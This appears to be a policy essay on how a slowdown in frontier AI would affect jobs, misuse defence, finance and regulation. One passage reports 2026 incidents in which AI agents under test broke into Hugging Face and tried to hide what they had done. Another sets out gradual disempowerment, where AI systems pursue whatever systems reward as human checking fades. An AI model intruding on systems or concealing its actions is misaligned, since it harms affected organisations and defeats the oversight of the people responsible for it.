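The best-known account of slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using those products, and firms, habits and laws have to adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, so a breakthrough in a lab may take a long time to reach a factory.

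For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. AI has also met obstacles. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but didn't help with new patients. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

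Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument also implies that a plateau at the frontier wouldn't feel like a standstill. Suppose existing models could do 20% of the work in an economy, firms used them for 5%, and that share rose by two percentage points a year. If the labs never improved their models again, workplaces would keep changing for seven and a half years.

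Radiology is a popular example of slow change. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because Mayo is one famous hospital and may have attracted more patients.

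Some critics accept this history but doubt that it will continue. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it does, displaced workers will have no new jobs to move to, however slowly the change comes. Labs could pay people to record themselves doing almost any task, then train models on the recordings. A plateau wouldn't settle whether AI will eventually do everything, because AI that can't replace a nurse in 2035 might do so in 2045.

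The journalist Derek Thompson is more worried about safety than about jobs. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is "normal". Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say Thompson agrees that the economy has looked normal so far, with American unemployment below 5% and employment rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he thinks AI's risks can surprise even its developers, which would justify unusually strong government powers.

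The events of 2026 supported some of the 2025 essay's claims and contradicted others. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a lab is developing and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. The first mistake is serious because slow adoption by customers offered no protection when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of models the company never meant to release.

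Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their view that dangerous behavior will develop gradually enough for people to notice. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and became notorious long before they could do serious harm. That is encouraging if models stay roughly as capable as they are, as they would in a plateau, but it is much weaker evidence about models that are improving quickly.

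### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. Many organizations already know how to build such models, and training costs for a given level of ability keep falling, so a government would have to monitor more and more people to enforce the limit. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a single flaw could also affect every user, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

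In their reply to Thompson, they add that restrictions can delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models closely follow the frontier. They consider a restriction extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a restriction has, the stronger its justification should be. By this standard, the government's order to withdraw two Anthropic models in June 2026 needed a very strong justification.

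The obstacles that give workers time to adjust also slow efforts to build resilience. A hacker can download a model and use it the same day, but a hospital may need years to replace its old software. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change. They want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and public money for finding and fixing weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids.

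Governments have done little of this so far. Congress has to provide the money, several agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organizations have to do the work. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. A long plateau would give governments time for the harder job, but they could also put it off.

Defense may also work better in some fields than in others. Programmers can repair software in hours, but nobody can strengthen people's immune systems that quickly. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities, which is easier to justify for biology than relying on adaptation alone.

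### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which moves, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any given model soon gets much cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

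Toner compares AI misuse to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* reaches a similar conclusion about models that run on local hardware.

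Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear warning of a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. Governments could use this time to train power grid operators, build defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. They could lengthen it by temporarily delaying open releases or by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier.

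Predicting dangerous capabilities early would help far more in a plateau. Suppose a dangerous capability lies seven points above the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, researchers already predict it, and open-weight models trail the frontier by four months.

| Growth of the index | Until the frontier gets there | Until open-weight models do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 10 months |
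| 6 points a year | 14 months | 18 months |
| 2 points a year | 42 months | 46 months |

Even if open-weight developers caught up completely, the slowest case would still give defenders three and a half years. They need years for work on the scale of checking the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Inspectors would have to visit 5,000 systems a month to finish in ten months, but about 1,100 a month to finish in 46 months.

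A plateau gives no such warning about capabilities that already exist. If the frontier stalled in 2027, that year's best hacking abilities would probably be cheap and widely available by 2030 and remain so for the rest of the decade. People may also find new techniques for getting more out of models that are already public, which could suddenly make thousands of downloaded copies more dangerous.

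Toner doesn't claim that preparation will be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once. The idea also applies only to misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI that is smarter than people and acts against them.

### Losing influence without a crisis

A plateau could also be dangerous because nothing dramatic happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

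1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's needs fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labor and thought.
3. If AI can do most of this work, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. AI will also pursue whatever the systems reward, including things that are bad for people.
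5. Losses in one system will spread to others, as when companies use profits from automation to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to direct resources or events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but the owners of AI could lose control too. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, so its managers will be under pressure to stop checking. Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will do most accounting in ten years, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then have to use AI because they can't hire enough accountants.

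In the milder outcome, people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Suppose people now direct 95% of spending and AI systems direct 5%, and that spending directed by people grows by 2% a year and spending directed by AI by 15%. People would still direct 85% of spending after ten years, but just under half after 25 years, even though they would be spending about 64% more than at the start. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

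To show how much the present economy depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues cite two figures: American consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. But the second figure also shows that a century of machines hasn't changed labor's share much. Their argument therefore depends on AI differing from earlier machines, in that it could take over the new jobs as well as the old ones.

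In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. Voters, unions and governments can also resist, and such conflicts are common in the history of technology. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers who believe a healthy bank will fail can ruin it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation that superintelligence is approaching.

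The reaction to the incidents of 2026 is some evidence for this. Kapoor and Narayanan call it fierce, although the harm was relatively small. But those incidents had a date, a victim and a company to blame. A manager who accepts an AI system's advice slightly more often every year gives nobody a reason to protest. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance to weaken as companies with AI profits gain influence over politics and culture. Jedlička's objection is a strong argument against the claim that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but a conflict could also end badly for them.

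Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. They think more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful of four major companies and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its license and shut down. They give social media as a counterexample, where harm is hard to trace to a product and competition pushed companies to be less careful.

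The two papers disagree mainly about which of these examples AI will resemble. A loss of influence seems closer to the social media example, since no crash would reveal it. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* raises a similar doubt, questioning whether a world in which chief executives leave many decisions to AI would be normal.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that governments would have to handle this risk mostly after models leave the lab, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can meet their needs. A government could start by measuring the problem, for example by recording how often officials overrule AI recommendations on benefits or visas and how many decisions no official sees. If officials overruled 8% of recommendations one year and 0.5% five years later, the AI might have improved,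 or the officials might have stopped checking. Testing officials with deliberately wrong recommendations would show which.

### Time to bargain over work and taxes

Workers can demand a share of the gains from automation while their employers still need them. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for a fund of about $29 million and protection from layoffs. Film and television writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Both groups could bargain because a strike was still expensive for their employers.

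A slow shift also lets employers cut jobs without laying anyone off. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of them retire every year. An occupation could lose a quarter of its jobs over ten years through retirement alone, but only about 4% over an 18-month takeoff. Much of the harm would still fall on young people, because employers would stop hiring in that occupation.

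Amodei proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for retraining, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one would get $15,000 a year. If 1% of the American workforce claimed that much, wage insurance would cost about $25 billion a year. At 10%, it would cost about $250 billion, so it is much easier to fund when few people lose their jobs at once.

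The United States has tried a limited version for workers over 50 who lost jobs because of foreign trade. They could claim half the difference between their old and new pay, up to a cap. Congress let the wider program lapse, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. A scheme for AI would need a way to decide whose pay had fallen because of AI. Insuring every displaced worker would avoid that problem but cost more.

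Taxes could change gradually too. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and profits 40%, with average tax rates of 25% and 15%. The government then collects 21% of national income. If wages fell to 50% over ten years, it would collect 20%. It could make up the difference by raising the tax rate on profits by 0.2 percentage points a year, to 17%. If wages fell to 20% of income, the rate on profits would need to be 20%. In practice, it might have to be higher, because companies can shift profits abroad more easily than workers can emigrate.

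The small yearly change is also a political problem. A government that loses revenue worth a tenth of a percent of national income every year can borrow instead of raising taxes, and companies would lobby against a tax to fix a problem that few voters have noticed. By the time the gap was large, those companies could have much more money to spend on lobbying.

Chinese imports did gradual but lasting damage to parts of the United States. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and employment in the most affected areas stayed low for at least a decade. National statistics can look good while particular towns decline. But cheap imports hit some regions much harder than others, whereas AI may affect office workers in every city, who might find it easier to organize.

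### Debts that depend on fast growth

Investors would probably notice a plateau before most workers did. Anthropic can meet its $895 billion in spending commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, and companies that borrow to buy chips depend on growth too.

To see how a slowdown could cause losses, suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% to buy chips that last five years. It has to pay its lenders about $24 billion a year, or $119 billion in total. The chips earn $10 billion in the first year.

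| Growth in earnings | Earned over five years | Left after repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $132 billion | $13 billion |
| 25% a year | $82 billion | −$37 billion |
| 10% a year | $61 billion | −$58 billion |

Growth of 25% a year, which would be excellent in most industries, would leave the company with a large loss. Even at 50%, it would need another $24 billion to get through the first three years.

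Circular deals could spread the losses. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If a lab with such a deal ran out of money, its suppliers would lose both a customer and part of their investment. Lending to a lab, a cloud company and a chipmaker would also spread risk less than lenders had thought, because all three would depend on the same sales.

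Slower progress would also help some borrowers, because their chips would stay useful for longer before newer models made them inadequate. In the example with 10% growth, chips that lasted eight years would earn $114 billion, enough to repay most of the loan if the lenders agreed to wait. Around the beginning of 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thought that a later arrival of human-level AI could leave some data center spending outdated, but it expected customers to adopt AI as quickly as before.

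A crash wouldn't destroy the technology. When the telecom boom ended in the early 2000s, WorldCom and other companies went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and new owners bought them cheaply. Chips lose value much faster than cables, so buyers of a failed AI company would have less time to benefit from its hardware.

#### Whether a rescue would tie a state to a lab

In November 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", since other labs could replace one that failed. This is a good argument if a single lab runs out of money because of its own mistakes. But a plateau would reduce every lab's expected profits at once, and a government might step in to protect banks and pension funds even if it didn't care about the labs.

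Governments that rescue companies often become their owners. The US government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG in 2008 and about 60% of General Motors in 2009. Britain took a majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and sold its last shares only in 2025. If a government owned 60% of a lab worth $500 billion and a new safety rule reduced that value by a tenth, taxpayers would lose $30 billion on paper, and the finance ministry would have a reason to oppose the rule.

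If the state had imposed the plateau, shareholders and lenders would also argue that it owed them compensation, and some would press it to lift the limit. A lab close to bankruptcy might cut its safety staff or release a model it would otherwise have held back.

A government can protect a failed company's customers without saving its shareholders. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court-appointed administrator kept supplying its roughly 1.5 million customers until another company took over. An administrator for a failed lab could keep existing models running, secure their parameters and look for a buyer. The government would need the legal powers before a lab failed, along with a rule on who may buy the models. Otherwise, a bankruptcy court might have to sell a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

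### How safety laws age

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to predict, but becomes hard to control once people depend on it widely. A plateau lengthens the period in between, when regulators know something about the technology and can still change how people use it. But laws written for a takeoff might not survive that long in a useful form.

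#### Laws that lapse

Some laws expire on a fixed date. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons was passed for ten years and ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Other laws remain in force while the agency that enforces them loses money and staff. A law against runaway AI would be easy to let lapse or underfund after eight years without a disaster. Its supporters might say it had prevented one, and its critics might say there had never been any danger, but neither side could easily prove its claim.

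An expiry date at least forces Congress to decide. It works better if the agency must collect evidence before the vote, such as how many dangerous models its tests caught, how many harmless ones they delayed, and what the testing cost.

#### Laws that protect incumbents

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to American airline routes from 1938. In the 40 years before deregulation, it let no new company join the major airlines on the main routes. An AI licensing board could keep out new labs in the same way if established labs helped write its tests and newcomers couldn't afford to take them. This could happen even if the leading labs didn't seek a slowdown for their own benefit, because a rule that starts out fair can become a barrier later.

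Numerical thresholds also become outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and researchers halve that amount every year. After five years it would take about 3 × 10²⁴, so a developer could build the dangerous model without reaching the threshold. If computing power also halves in price every two years, a training run that costs $32 million now will cost $1 million in ten years. The threshold would then burden small companies whose models are harmless.

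Companies run into this problem with their own rules. Amodei writes that minor items on a fixed list of safety requirements can take up 95% of the effort, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can change its own policy, but changing a law is much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor add that laws tend to make categories rigid. A rule for all AI in insurance, for example, may treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims.

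#### Laws that improve through trial

Regulators can also learn from failures. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced limits that pause trading when prices move too sharply. Clear rules can speed up diffusion as well as restrain it. After the Federal Aviation Administration set such rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

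Amodei now wants a similar agency for AI. He at first supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew enough to write precise safety rules. Regular testing would suit a plateau well. With one new generation of models a year, an agency could revise its tests nine or ten times in a decade. If a new generation arrived every two months, the tests might always be out of date.

Learning depends on incidents that are serious enough to notice but not catastrophic, so it works best for fraud, faulty medical tools and most hacking, and worst for an engineered pandemic. California's SB 53 already requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A federal law could go further and let the regulator change technical thresholds within limits Congress sets, so that a dispute over one threshold wouldn't block every revision.

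### Institutions that would help at either speed

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several policies they call "no regret" because these would help whichever view of AI turned out to be right. They include early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protections and more technical experts in government. The table applies the same test to these and some of the other measures above.

| Institution | In a long plateau | In a rapid takeoff |
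|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Shows which rules need changing | Alerts officials to trouble inside a lab |
| Technical experts in government | Update tests and thresholds | Can advise on an emergency within days |
| Evaluators inside labs | Check whether progress has really slowed | Report on models before release |
| DNA screening and software repair | Protect against cheap models | Remove easy targets before the takeoff starts |
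| Wage insurance for all displaced workers | Supports a steady flow of people changing jobs | Gives governments a working system to expand |
| Rules for running a failed lab | Keep services going after a financial crash | Keep model parameters secure in a crisis |

Some of these institutions would need automatic triggers to work in a takeoff. American unemployment insurance already pays benefits for longer in states where unemployment passes a certain level. Wage insurance could expand in the same way when employment fell sharply, without a new law from Congress. A testing agency could switch from yearly to monthly reviews if the labs' rate of progress doubled.

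Other policies help in one scenario and may do harm in the other. Open-weight models and competition between many labs would spread the benefits of a plateau and prevent any one company from controlling them. In a takeoff, they would give more people access to dangerous systems and leave more labs racing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and would cautiously support open models and competition for now, but they want governments to be ready to change course.

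Governments can reverse some of these policies more easily than others. They can combine two regulators or allow a company merger later, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They could therefore start by requiring a short delay before the open release of any model with a new dangerous capability, and shorten or end the delay once defenders had prepared. If progress were slow, users would lose little by waiting six months, because the older open models would be nearly as good.
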